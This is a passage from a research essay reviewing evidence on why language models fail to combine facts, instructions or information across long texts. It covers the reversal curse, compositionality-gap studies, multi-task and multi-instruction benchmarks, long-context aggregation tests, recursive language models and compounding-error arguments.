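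The problem persists in 2026 under ordinary training, at least in small models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible. Other facts appeared in only one direction. Models trained to predict the next word, including Google's open model Gemma-3 4B, scored close to 0% when asked for the missing direction.

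Training a model to fill in hidden words helps a great deal. Gemma trained this way reached 45.0% on facts about fictional celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between invented things. BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% and 60.2%. But when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first name in a fact, the scores fell to zero. The method works by giving the model practice at the reverse question in another form. Inside the models, the two directions of a fact also looked like separate entries, with no simple operation leading from one to the other. This method is a weaker fix than the one in Detkov and Thomson's inverse worlds, where the models learned a relation between two actions and applied it to transitions they had never practised.

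Models can reverse a fact much more easily when it is in the prompt. According to *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 still made errors on father-and-son sentences with the answer in the prompt, while the larger Mistral-7B nearly solved the problem. The reversal curse is therefore good evidence about how models store facts, but it doesn't show that current models can't reason backwards.

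### Too little data, or the wrong lesson?

One objection is that many of these failures reflect thin data or too little computation, and that larger models trained on more text will outgrow them. There is good evidence for this. Adding a small number of ring positions to KataGo's training data quickly improved its judgement of familiar rings. Chou and Hoang's networks avoided the shortcut once they had a second layer, and Coda-Forno and colleagues note that adding reversed copies of facts to the training text can cure the reversal curse. Ye and colleagues' results fit less well, because adding layers didn't help their networks, while leaving out the hardest training graphs did.

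*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) gives another reason not to blame what the models have learned. It argues that language models already contain the patterns they need but lack a layer that selects the right ones and checks the result. After two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition, every leading model Chang tested answered 11 to "8 − 3". This shows how easily a prompt can change which pattern a model uses, but it doesn't explain why Detkov and Thomson's models failed on a single step that required no selection or coordination. A separate program could work around a missing reverse fact by querying the model for every person's parent until the answer was Mary, but then the program would be doing the integration.

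Two experiments can distinguish a shortage of data from a problem with what training rewards. The first adds relevant examples or computation without changing the training method. If the model had too little data, accuracy on withheld cases should rise. The second changes only what the model has to predict. If accuracy rises sharply, the data already contained enough information.

Detkov and Thomson ran both. In the composition world, compositional training scored 2% when 31 of the training transitions fitted the constraint, 24% with 256 and 93% with 922. Next-state training stayed at chance throughout. In the inverse world, it also stayed at chance with a model about 30 times larger, eight times as many states and up to 300,000 training steps. More data helped only when the training method rewarded learning the constraint. Their largest networks in these worlds had only about ten million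 parameters, but the 14-billion-parameter language model that was given text about the middle person did no better.

In Go, attempted repairs have changed the training games or the network's design, but not what the network is trained to predict. Attacks using new kinds of rings of stones still beat the repaired engines. That could mean that the rings added to the training games weren't varied enough, or that learning to predict moves and winners does little to make a network learn what all rings have in common. Training two engines on the same games, but having one also predict something that depends on the whole ring, would help distinguish these explanations.

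## Do language models fail to combine tasks they can do separately?

Many of the training experiments used small, purpose-built models. The language models behind chatbots show a similar weakness on questions of only a sentence or two, so the length of the input can't explain the difficulty.

Press and colleagues gave this weakness its usual name, the compositionality gap, in 2023. They measured how often a model gets a two-step question wrong when it can answer both parts correctly on their own. According to Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), the gap stayed at about 40% regardless of model size. Larger models usually know more facts, but in these tests they were no better at combining two facts they knew.

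In the same year, Dziri and colleagues studied longer chains of steps in *Faith and Fate* and found that accuracy fell exponentially with chain length. Compounding error also produces this decline, so the decline alone is weak evidence of a failure to integrate. But Dziri and colleagues also proposed that models match solution patterns they saw in training instead of learning a systematic procedure, as Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues summarize in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026).

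A later paper, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), notes that these failures vary a lot between subjects and test settings. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues point out that a model can answer a sub-question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. When they also required correct answers to several rewordings of each question, the measured failure rate fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

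### Silent steps and written steps

A model's ability to combine two tasks depends heavily on whether it is allowed to write down the first step before it answers. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps within a single pass through its layers.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests silent reasoning with about the simplest two-step question possible. A prompt might give the birth years of Anna, Ben and Carla, say that Dan was born in the same year as Ben, add two more statements of that kind, and ask when Dan was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The models had up to eight billion parameters and had trained on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text, but none reliably beat guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Larger models may do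 better.

Combining facts is no easier when the model has to recall them from training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model might know who X's friend is and when that friend was born, but be unable to give the birthday of "X's friend". For a held-out group of people, the baseline models answered 97% of the one-step questions correctly, but in most of the settings tested they rarely got the combined question right, even when they had both steps right.

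A user can avoid this problem by letting the model write out its intermediate steps. What the model can do without writing still matters, because it computes each written step internally. A model that could complete two steps for each one it wrote would get twice as far in a chain of thought of the same length.

### What longer reasoning changes

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Yu and colleagues tested how much the extra writing helps on questions about historical dates. One question asks the model to put four events in order: the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. They counted a question only if the model reliably knew every date and answered every sub-question correctly.

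When the prompt asked for one to four sentences of reasoning, as in the standard test, Qwen3-8B failed 57% of the questions that combined about four facts and 92% of those that combined about eight. With up to 16,000 tokens for reasoning, it corrected 23 of the 32 failures in the comparison. Its failure rate was then between 19% and 29% and did not clearly rise with the number of facts.

These samples are small, and they compare short reasoning with long reasoning, not written reasoning with none. But the comparison still helps to identify why a model fails. A model that succeeds when it reasons at greater length must already represent the facts and the task well enough to combine them, so it failed before because it reasoned too little. If it still fails after long reasoning, the problem is more likely to be in how it represents them.

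By this test, Qwen3-8B's trouble putting events in order came almost entirely from a lack of room to reason. It failed 93% of the four-event ordering questions in the standard test, but only 4% of ordering questions overall when allowed long reasoning. Even with long reasoning, it failed 53% of the questions that asked which events came after a given one. Some of those failures may come from the scoring. The published example asks which of four events came after Magna Carta and has at least two right answers, the Black Death and the printing press. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures from several models and attributed 28% to scoring or formatting.

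Difficulty recalling facts doesn't explain the failures either. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly older model, questions about invented families, places and numbers, with all the facts in the prompt. It answered every sub-question correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and it failed most of those 36 as a whole. (The published failure rate is 88.9%, but the figures for the separate kinds of question add up to 77.8%.)

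Training can reduce these failures without adding knowledge. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with two and four facts and rewarded it for correct final answers. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 70% to 25%, but on eight-fact questions it fell only from 81% to 74%. A longer training run that included eight-fact questions lowered the eight-fact failure rate to 36%. So the model learned to combine about as many facts as it had practised with, rather than to combine facts in general. Training the model to imitate written reasoning, with no reward for correct answers, made it slightly worse.

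### Two documents in two languages

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* studies two-step questions that require information from two documents, both given to the model. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other says she became chief of protocol. The researchers removed every question that the tested models could answer without one of the documents. They then translated the rest from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese so that the question and the documents could be in different languages.

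The table shows how often Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had answered both sub-questions correctly when it got the whole question wrong.

| Language of the question | Everything in that language | Languages mixed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 11% |
| French | 16% | 10% |
| Russian | 3% | 5% |
| Arabic | 17% | 10% |
| Chinese | 18% | 8% |

These figures are shares of the model's wrong answers, so they would be lower as shares of all questions. They also aren't comparable with Press and colleagues' 40%, which is a share of the questions whose parts the model got right. In at least 82% of its errors, Gemma also got one of the parts wrong. Mixing languages generally lowered its overall scores, but for every language except Russian it reduced the share of errors in which Gemma had got the parts right.

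Gemma also sometimes answered the whole question correctly despite failing one of its parts. When the question was in Chinese and the languages were mixed, it had failed the first sub-question in 33% of the cases where it got the whole question right. The first document still contributed at least a third of the measured influence on its answer, so Gemma wasn't simply ignoring it. Adding other documents on similar topics also made it fail more often. A model can apparently use a fact to answer a larger question even when it can't state that fact if asked directly, so testing the parts separately can understate what it can do as well as overstate it.

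Telling Gemma to think step by step fixed only some of the cases in which it could answer both sub-questions but not the original question. It did much better when the researchers gave it the sub-questions one at a time, then showed it its own answers and asked the original question again. In these cases, the average word overlap with the correct answer rose from 7% to 40%. Because the researchers supplied the sub-questions, this suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out which sub-questions to ask.

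Even 40% is oddly low, because the answer to the second sub-question is also the answer to the whole question, so a model that has it only needs to repeat it. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be in the wording or language of the answer. Answering in the wrong language was a common mistake when the question was in Arabic, Chinese or Russian and the documents were not.

### Ten tasks in one prompt

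Li and colleagues tested whether language models still get each task right when one prompt contains several. For each model, they chose tasks that it had solved alone in three out of three attempts. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these tasks, unchanged, into one prompt and asked for the answers in order. They scored each task separately and compared the result with fresh attempts at the same task alone.

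Separate scoring rules out compounding error, because a wrong answer to one task leaves the other scores untouched.

Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, lost about seven percentage points of accuracy when given ten tasks in one prompt from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Several smaller open models lost more. Accuracy fell on every set of tasks except two that need little reasoning. Opus lost only 0.9 points on the whole of GPQA-Diamond with six tasks per prompt. That test used smaller groups and included questions that Opus sometimes misses alone, which leave more room for improvement than tasks it nearly always solves.

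Li and colleagues argue that the models spread their reasoning too thinly. They labelled the tasks so that they could tell which part of a chain of thought dealt with which task. If T(k) is the number of tokens a model spends on a task when the prompt contains k tasks, then approximately

T(k) / T(1) = k^m

where m had a median of −0.54 across the open models and sets of tasks. With ten tasks, each one gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The total still grows, but only to about three times as much reasoning for ten times as many tasks. Nothing forced the models to economize like this, since most responses filled less than a quarter of the context window.

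Easy and hard tasks lose about the same proportion of their tokens in a group, but hard tasks need most of theirs. Suppose one task needs 500 tokens and gets 2,000 when it's alone, while another needs 3,000 and gets 4,000. If each gets 29% of that in a group, they get 580 and 1,160, so the model still solves the first but fails the second. The results fit this pattern, with the largest drops on tasks that take long reasoning when done alone. Each model failed mostly the same tasks at every group size.

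The researchers also gave the model single tasks and cut off its reasoning at the length it had used when tasks were grouped. Accuracy fell in the same pattern but by a larger amount, probably because interrupting the reasoning does more damage than letting the model plan a shorter answer. Shorter reasoning is therefore enough to cause failures, even with no other tasks in the prompt.

It's less clear that more reasoning would remove these failures. When Li and colleagues put the vulnerable tasks into small groups and the others into large ones, average accuracy returned to about what it had been for single tasks, while the models used 43% fewer tokens. But smaller groups would also help if the tasks were distracting the model from one another. A better test would keep all ten tasks in one prompt and make the model reason about each for as long as it does when given that task alone.

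The explanation is also less certain for Opus, because the researchers measured reasoning per task only in open models. With six tasks on GPQA-Diamond, Opus's total output per task fell by 18%, compared with an average of 61% across all the models. The newest open model in the study, Qwen3.8 27B, also cut its reasoning much less than the older ones did, so better training may be able to change this behavior.

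None of these tasks depended on the others, so the models never had to combine their results. A model that fails here has neglected some of the tasks, which is different from being unable to combine their results.

### Many instructions for one answer

Instructions about a single piece of writing do have to be met together, in the same text. Vasileva asked 15 models for short texts that followed between one and 12 instructions. A prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using only words of up to eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Computer code checked each text, which passed only if it followed every instruction.

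GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that did best, followed a single instruction 98.4% of the time. If it were as reliable on each of seven instructions, and the failures were independent, it would follow all seven 89% of the time, but it did so less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three instructions or fewer.

Most of that large shortfall comes from GPT-5.5 following each individual instruction less reliably as prompts got longer, rather than from a failure to combine instructions. Its success rate on each instruction fell to 85.8% with six instructions and 83.8% with seven. If successes were independent, a rate of 85.8% would mean following all six instructions about 40% of the time, but GPT-5.5 did so at least half the time.

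Vasileva makes a similar comparison across all the models. Success exceeds the independence prediction by 26 points with one instruction and by about one point with 12. Neither figure is good evidence. With one instruction there is nothing to combine, and the excess seems to arise because the prediction uses each instruction's average success over prompts of every length. With 12, the predicted and actual rates are both close to zero.

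The correlations between failures are more informative. If models had trouble reconciling instructions, following one should make them more likely to break another, so failures should be negatively correlated. Vasileva found almost no sign of this in 601 pairs of instructions. The average correlation was 0.067, where zero means no relationship, and only one pair had a negative correlation. The strongest positive correlations had simple causes, such as a wrong number of sentences breaking two instructions at once. This counts against a special difficulty with combining instructions, at least for compatible ones. However, Vasileva's program had discarded combinations it classified as impossible, including about 98% of those with 12 instructions, so the test may have left out many of the instructions that interact most.

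The models had the most trouble keeping to instructions that require attention throughout a text, such as an exact word count. They could still include a particular word fairly easily. Asking them to plan first didn't help. Allowing five attempts instead of one did help, but only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts were independent, because the models tended to fail the same prompts again.

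Most models were limited to 4,096 output tokens, and some used them all on reasoning. A larger limit helped some models considerably. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five instructions instead of three, and Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second. This limit was part of the test, whereas the models that Li and colleagues studied cut their reasoning short without one.

### Which failures are really failures of integration?

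Compounding error explains much of the collapse in performance on long lists of instructions, because a text has to satisfy every instruction. But each instruction also becomes harder to follow as the list grows. Output limits explain part of that added difficulty, and the difficulty of keeping track of several things at once may explain more.

A short reasoning budget best explains most of Qwen3-8B's failures on historical dates, because longer reasoning corrected them. It's also the most likely explanation for the failures on ten-task prompts, although this hasn't been tested directly. Gemma's failures across two documents are harder to explain. Supplying the sub-questions helped a lot, which suggests Gemma had trouble splitting up the question, but it still made some errors when it was given the answers to those sub-questions.

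When the models fail two-step questions that they must answer without writing out the steps, those are true integration failures, since the models can do each step separately but not both together. These failures are also the easiest to work around, by having the model write down the intermediate answer.

The best candidates for integration failures that persist when models reason in writing are the math problems of Wang and colleagues, which models failed even when given every intermediate answer. The researchers reviewed 100 problems that one of their models had never solved and labelled 18 as genuine failures to combine steps. They then gave those 18, with all the intermediate answers, to Qwen3-8B, a different model of the same size, which solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. They also found that five of the 18 had faulty reference answers and one had a wrong intermediate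 answer.

In a small trial with ten programming problems, supplying the parts worked far better than it had in mathematics. The share of successful attempts rose from 6.5% with no help to 88.8% with a plan and working code for each part. So genuine integration failures do occur when models can write out their reasoning, but probably in far fewer than the 24% to 37% of problems that Wang and colleagues counted after removing apparent grading errors. None of the six models in that count was a frontier model of 2026.

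## Why do language models miss what a long text says as a whole?

Language models still misjudge what a long text says as a whole, even though current ones can process a whole novel at once. Because they use attention, distance between passages shouldn't be the obstacle that distance was for KataGo's convolutional layers. The length at which models start to fail depends on the task.

### Finding, aggregating and tracking

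Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B three tasks on texts of several lengths. For retrieval, the model had to reproduce four conspicuous strings planted in the text. For aggregation, it had to name the most frequent words, which requires counting words across the whole text. For tracking, it had to follow six updates that each depend on the one before. A text might set A to 512, set B equal to A many pages later, and set C equal to B later still. The table shows how many of 30 trials the model got right.

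| Length in tokens | Retrieval | Aggregation | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| 16,000 | 30 | 29 | 9 |
| 28,000 | 30 | 27 | 10 |

Chance could explain the small dip in aggregation but not the collapse in tracking. A lack of depth doesn't explain the collapse either, because the model followed the same six steps every time in the short text. Compounding error could explain it if each step failed about 18% of the time. That rate would be surprisingly high for a model that found all 120 planted strings at 16,000 tokens. But a line such as "B equals A" is easier to overlook than a conspicuous string, so the model may have missed some of the lines instead of failing to connect them.

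Two larger models from the same family, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B made no tracking errors at any of these lengths. The Qwen3-8B results therefore show that the three abilities can fail separately, but not that current models have trouble with six steps.

### Planted sentences

Researchers first tested models on long inputs mostly by hiding one sentence in irrelevant text and asking about it. *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of the input than near either end. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that a larger context window doesn't automatically improve reasoning.

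*Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, tested 18 models that were current in 2025 and found that the position of the planted sentence had no notable effect in a similar task. But the models became less reliable as the input grew, even though the question and the planted sentence stayed the same. They did worse still when the text contained distractors that nearly answered the question. For a question about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, the distractors included advice from a college professor and the classmate's worst advice. Chroma, which published the work, develops retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble.

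Finding a planted sentence in a long text is now too easy a test to be informative. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that frontier models do this reliably in more than a million tokens, but have much more trouble when the answer depends on nearly every line.

### Classifying thousands of items and counting them

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *OOLONG*, built such a test by joining many short texts into one input. A miniature version, invented here, might contain five app reviews:

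| Date | User | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 17 | Crashes every time I open it |
| 9 March | 42 | Love the new layout |
| 2 April | 17 | Works perfectly now |
| 5 April | 8 | It deleted my photos |
| 11 April | 42 | Best app I own |

The reviews have no labels, so the model has to infer that the second, third and fifth are positive. A counting question might be how many reviews are positive, and the answer is three. A question about users might be which label is more common for users 17 and 42. The answer is "positive", which applies to three of their four reviews. A question about time might be whether the positive share rose after 1 April. It did, from one of two reviews to two of three.

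Each step is easy, but a 128,000-token list would hold about 2,500 reviews. These answers are global properties because no single review determines any of them.

For numerical answers, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error's size, so an answer that is off by one earns 75% of the credit and one that is off by ten earns 6%. On long lists, even a low rate of labeling errors can therefore lose most of the credit. A model that labels 99% of 2,500 reviews correctly will mislabel about 25. Even if mistakes in both directions are equally likely and partly cancel, the count will typically be off by about four, which earns less than a third of the credit. Accumulated labeling errors could thus produce low scores even if the model counts correctly.

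To test how much of the difficulty came from labeling the items, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each one. The scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger on longer inputs. Most of the difficulty was therefore in picking out the relevant items and counting them.

The original 2025 models all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. A later revision added newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which did best:

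| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 56.8% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 23.1% |

In many of the failures, the model gives no answer rather than a wrong count. GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5 largely because it often declined to try. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. At the same length, Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit before answering on 45% of the questions. Longer reasoning had corrected many of Qwen3-8B's mistakes about historical dates, but here it can use up the space needed for the answer. Beyond 64,000 tokens, a higher reasoning setting did not noticeably help GPT-5-nano, a small model.

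All of these models are about a year old or older, so they may understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

### Five ways to make a search harder

In *PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a task that a few lines of code can solve. The input is a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, and the model has to find the only five consecutive strings that are in alphabetical order. They made the task harder in several ways while keeping the input at about 128,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy at high reasoning settings, with up to 16,000 tokens of output.

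| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five strings in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run in alphabetical order | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find five in order, with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find five in order, with the near misses grouped around the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The first two tasks have the same answer, because the planted run of five is also the longest. But a model asked for five strings in order can stop when it finds them. To be sure that a run is the longest, it has to check the rest of the list and remember the longest run so far. The comparison shows that a task is harder when the model has to consider the whole input, even if the answer stays the same.

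Jain and Velingker call this change quantifier complexity. They also varied the amount of computation. When the models could check each string for a given pattern without comparing it with its neighbours, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and Gemini 93%. To enlarge the search without lengthening the input, they shortened the strings and increased their number to about 60,000. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%, even with an output limit of 128,000 tokens.

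The remaining two changes concern near misses and where they are placed. A near miss is five strings in order except for one swapped pair in the middle. It isn't clear why eight more near misses would cause the collapse to around 1%, since a random list of this size should already contain hundreds by chance. In lists of words from real documents, scattered near misses lowered Opus only from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4 at 36%. Grouping them around the answer probably helps because it creates an unusual region that the model can find easily.

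The main cause of failure was running out of output tokens. Jain and Velingker gave Opus 64,000 tokens on five questions where it had run out, and it either ran out again or declined to answer after writing at least 50,000 tokens. The scores therefore measure how efficiently a model searches as well as whether it can recognize the answer.

### Relations between distant passages

Counting treats every item alike, but many questions about a long document depend on how particular passages are related. *WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 481 such questions about 214 real documents, including incident reports and little-known novels.

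To answer one question about a novel of roughly 950,000 tokens, a model must compare two episodes in which missing messages make an innocent person look guilty. About 9% of the way through, Aunt Dean burns two letters, so Jack seems to have sailed against the Rector's wishes. About 80% of the way through, Mamie comes home with a child and no proof of marriage. Her husband later returns with the certificate and explains that his letters had gone to Ireland and that he had been wounded. A good answer has to distinguish the deliberate suppression of messages in Jack's case from the missing proof and failed contact in Mamie's.

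Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 96.7% of the credit for this question. Qwen3.7-Plus earned 36.7% because it identified the shared theme in the relevant material but merged the two causes into one general misunderstanding, although the question asked how they differed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best of the 18 systems overall, at 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 72.6% and GPT-5.5 at 71.0%. Scores varied by the type of relation tested. The systems averaged 70% when several clues pointed to the same conclusion, 61% on comparisons and 49% on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. They averaged 53% to 54% on questions about causes, explanations and the order of events.

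Chen and colleagues included every kind of relation at every main document length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point range. The range suggests that the kind of reasoning matters as well as the search for clues. But the clues for a "what if" question may also be harder to recognize, and the averages include systems whose context windows couldn't hold the longest documents.

### Is the hard part finding or combining?

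A supplied-evidence test, which hands the model the relevant material, is an obvious way to separate the two. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMLENS*, ran one with long conversations that mix text and pictures. Some questions require facts from three to eight separate sessions, such as a count of the different items a user has shown or a sum of several prices. With the full conversation at 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 answered 28.2% of these correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.2%. When the models received only the relevant facts and pictures, they scored 100% and 90%. (The second test left out questions that didn't need a picture, so the two sets of questions differ somewhat.)

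Ren and colleagues conclude that the main problem is retrieval, and a rough calculation supports them. GPT-5.4 answered 69.5% of questions about a single fact in the full conversation. If it found each fact independently at that rate, it would find three out of three facts 34% of the time and eight out of eight 5% of the time. Its score of 28.2% is within that range, and Gemini's score is higher than the same calculation predicts. Missed facts are therefore enough to explain the low scores, without any failure to integrate the facts. The comparison is loose because many of the single-fact questions also require the model to identify something in a picture.

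Some of their other results seem to be evidence against this. They classified 73% of the errors on these questions at 128,000 tokens as reasoning errors, and systems that were good at finding single facts weren't reliably good at combining several. Ren and colleagues think the models reason correctly about the wrong set of facts. That is plausible. The weak correlation between finding and combining facts may also mean little when most systems score below 30%.

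The larger difficulty is that supplying the evidence can do part of the integration for the model. Suppose a user asks how many different houseplants they have shown the assistant over several months. The model has to find every plant, recognize repeats and leave out the neighbour's garden. Someone who gives it only the relevant pictures has already done much of that work. A perfect score then shows that the model can count a short list, but not that it could have assembled the list by reading everything.

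Banerjee and colleagues also blame retrieval, but in their case a separate search program selects passages for the model. On questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles, the program's top ten passages included at least one of the facts 82% of the time but all of them only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 questions correctly from those passages, and 86% when it received all the relevant articles plus 20 irrelevant ones. The comparison is uneven because the search program had to choose from 609 articles. Still, the 86% result shows that a 2025 model could often find and combine a few facts across about 240,000 characters of text.

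A search program helps even less when most of the text matters. Besides the synthetic lists, Bertsch and colleagues used transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show and asked about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand. Letting GPT-5 search the text and run code for up to five steps lowered its score by 16 points on questions about one episode and by 18 points on questions about two.

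Evidence also suggests that long inputs are hard to read even when the facts are easy to find. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell as inputs grew longer, despite perfect retrieval. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned Oolong's records into questions with two possible answers. For example, a model might have to choose "Handle Immediately" if more than 100 different users had reported an error and "Continue Monitoring" otherwise. On inputs that fitted into the context window, Qwen 3.6 scored at most 57.4% when it read the records itself, not much better than guessing. When given an estimate of the relevant number, it scored 96.8%.

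These experiments remove different parts of the work:

| Experiment | What the model no longer has to do | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Find the relevant facts | Combine a few facts | 90% to 100% correct |
| Bertsch and colleagues | Label each item | Select and count many items | 0.8 to 10.9 points better |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 | Label, select and count | Use the resulting number | 96.8% correct, up from 57.4% |

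The results are compatible because the tasks differ in how much of the text matters. When an answer depends on five facts in a long conversation, the main risk is missing one, and combining them is easy. When it depends on 2,500 reviews, the model has little irrelevant text to search through, but it has to process every review exactly once and keep a running result, and this seems to be where it fails.

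WildTrace is in between, but its design limits what it can add to this dispute. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that strong models could answer when given the relevant passages. This ensures the questions are fair but removes those on which combining the evidence would be hard even after finding it.

### Letting the model split the text

A chain of thought lets a model count as it goes, but the model still has to work with the whole input in view. Zhang and colleagues' recursive language model keeps the input outside the model, as a variable in a Python program, and at first shows the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, and the code can call a language model on each part. The program keeps the results and passes back only short excerpts of what it prints. The model can then write more code or return an answer.

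Given a list of app reviews, the model might write a program that sends 50 reviews at a time to another model for labelling and then counts the labels exactly. No single model call has to process thousands of reviews.

On 50 Oolong questions with about 131,000 tokens each, this raised GPT-5's score from 44% to 56%, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the parts. The gain is only about six questions, so its size is uncertain. When the program couldn't call a model on the parts, the score was 36%, because code can search for keywords but can't judge what a sentence is about.

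The gain was much larger on a harder version, Oolong-Pairs, where the model must list all pairs of entries that satisfy some condition. A list of 800 entries contains about 320,000 pairs. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 58 with one level of recursion. It reached 76 when the models handling the parts could split them further, up to three levels deep. The test has only 20 questions, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Some of the gain probably arises because a program can assemble a very long list that a model would struggle to write out.

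Recursion depends on the model writing good code. The open model Qwen3-Coder's score on Oolong rose from 36% to 48% with one level of recursion but fell to 26% with two. The model often made syntax errors, and more levels meant more programs that could fail. How a model first divided up the task also mattered a lot, although models often recovered from a bad first attempt. A typical run with GPT-5 cost less than a direct answer, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average cost above that of a direct answer.

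Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on problems with many interdependent steps. GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With hints about how to divide the problems, the method beat the ordinary model in every subject. It is obvious where to split a long list, but finding where to divide a mathematical problem can be a large part of solving it.

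### Keeping a running aggregate

In Song and colleagues' method, a program updates a small summary as each record arrives. The method uses an established technique, HyperLogLog, to estimate counts such as the number of different users in a list.

The program converts each user's name into a fixed, random-looking string of bits. Part of the string selects one of 2,048 registers, and the number of zeros at the start of the rest determines a rank. The update is

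register ← max(register, rank)

High ranks are rare, so high values across the registers indicate that many different users have appeared. If a user appears again, the name produces the same register and rank, so nothing changes. To combine the summaries of two parts of a text, the program takes the larger value in each register. A user who appears in both parts still counts only once, which avoids the kind of double counting that Wu suspects in KataGo.

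Song and colleagues argue that attention is poorly suited to this kind of counting because it takes weighted averages. The lists (0, 2) and (1) both average 1, but adding a 0 to each gives averages of 2/3 and 1/2, so the average of a combined list can't be worked out from the averages of its parts alone. Repeating a record also generally changes an average, but it shouldn't change the number of different users. A single attention average therefore isn't enough, though a transformer with many layers may still be able to count in some other way.

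The summary takes up 2,048 bytes however long the text is. With m registers, the typical error is about 1.04/√m, or 2.3% for 2,048 registers. In a test with a million records, the average error was 1.6%. Splitting a list into as many as 256 parts and merging their summaries gave exactly the same result as one pass through the whole list.

Across 3,969 questions, Qwen 3.6 chose correctly 89.0% of the time with these estimates and 93.0% with exact numbers. Gemma 4 scored 99.2% and 100%. When the models could write and run a program, both scored 100% on a sample of 1,200 questions, but Qwen wrote an average of 1,260 tokens per question, compared with about two when it received the estimate.

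The tests leave out a hard part of the task, which is extracting the records from the text. Song and colleagues instead built the records from the labels and user names in Oolong's data. A system that mislabels a complaint or treats two spellings of a name as two people would produce a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The method also handles only a few operations, such as counting distinct items and measuring how much two groups overlap. HyperLogLog ignores the order of the records, so it couldn't follow Verma's six updates.

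It also doesn't help explain how Jack's missing letters differ from Mamie's. A recursive model might do better, since it could search each chapter for missing messages and compare what it found. But Chen and colleagues tested only models that read the whole document directly, so their results don't show whether splitting a novel would preserve the relation between two distant episodes.

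## Do integration failures persist in long tasks and teams of agents?

When a model works on a task for hours, much of what it reads is text or code it wrote earlier, so an error in the first hour can affect everything that follows. The books and lists researchers use to test long inputs don't contain the model's own mistakes.

### A constant error rate

If compounding error is the only problem, a model that gets every step right with the same probability p will complete t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for H, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s:

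H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. This improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can handle is still growing fast.

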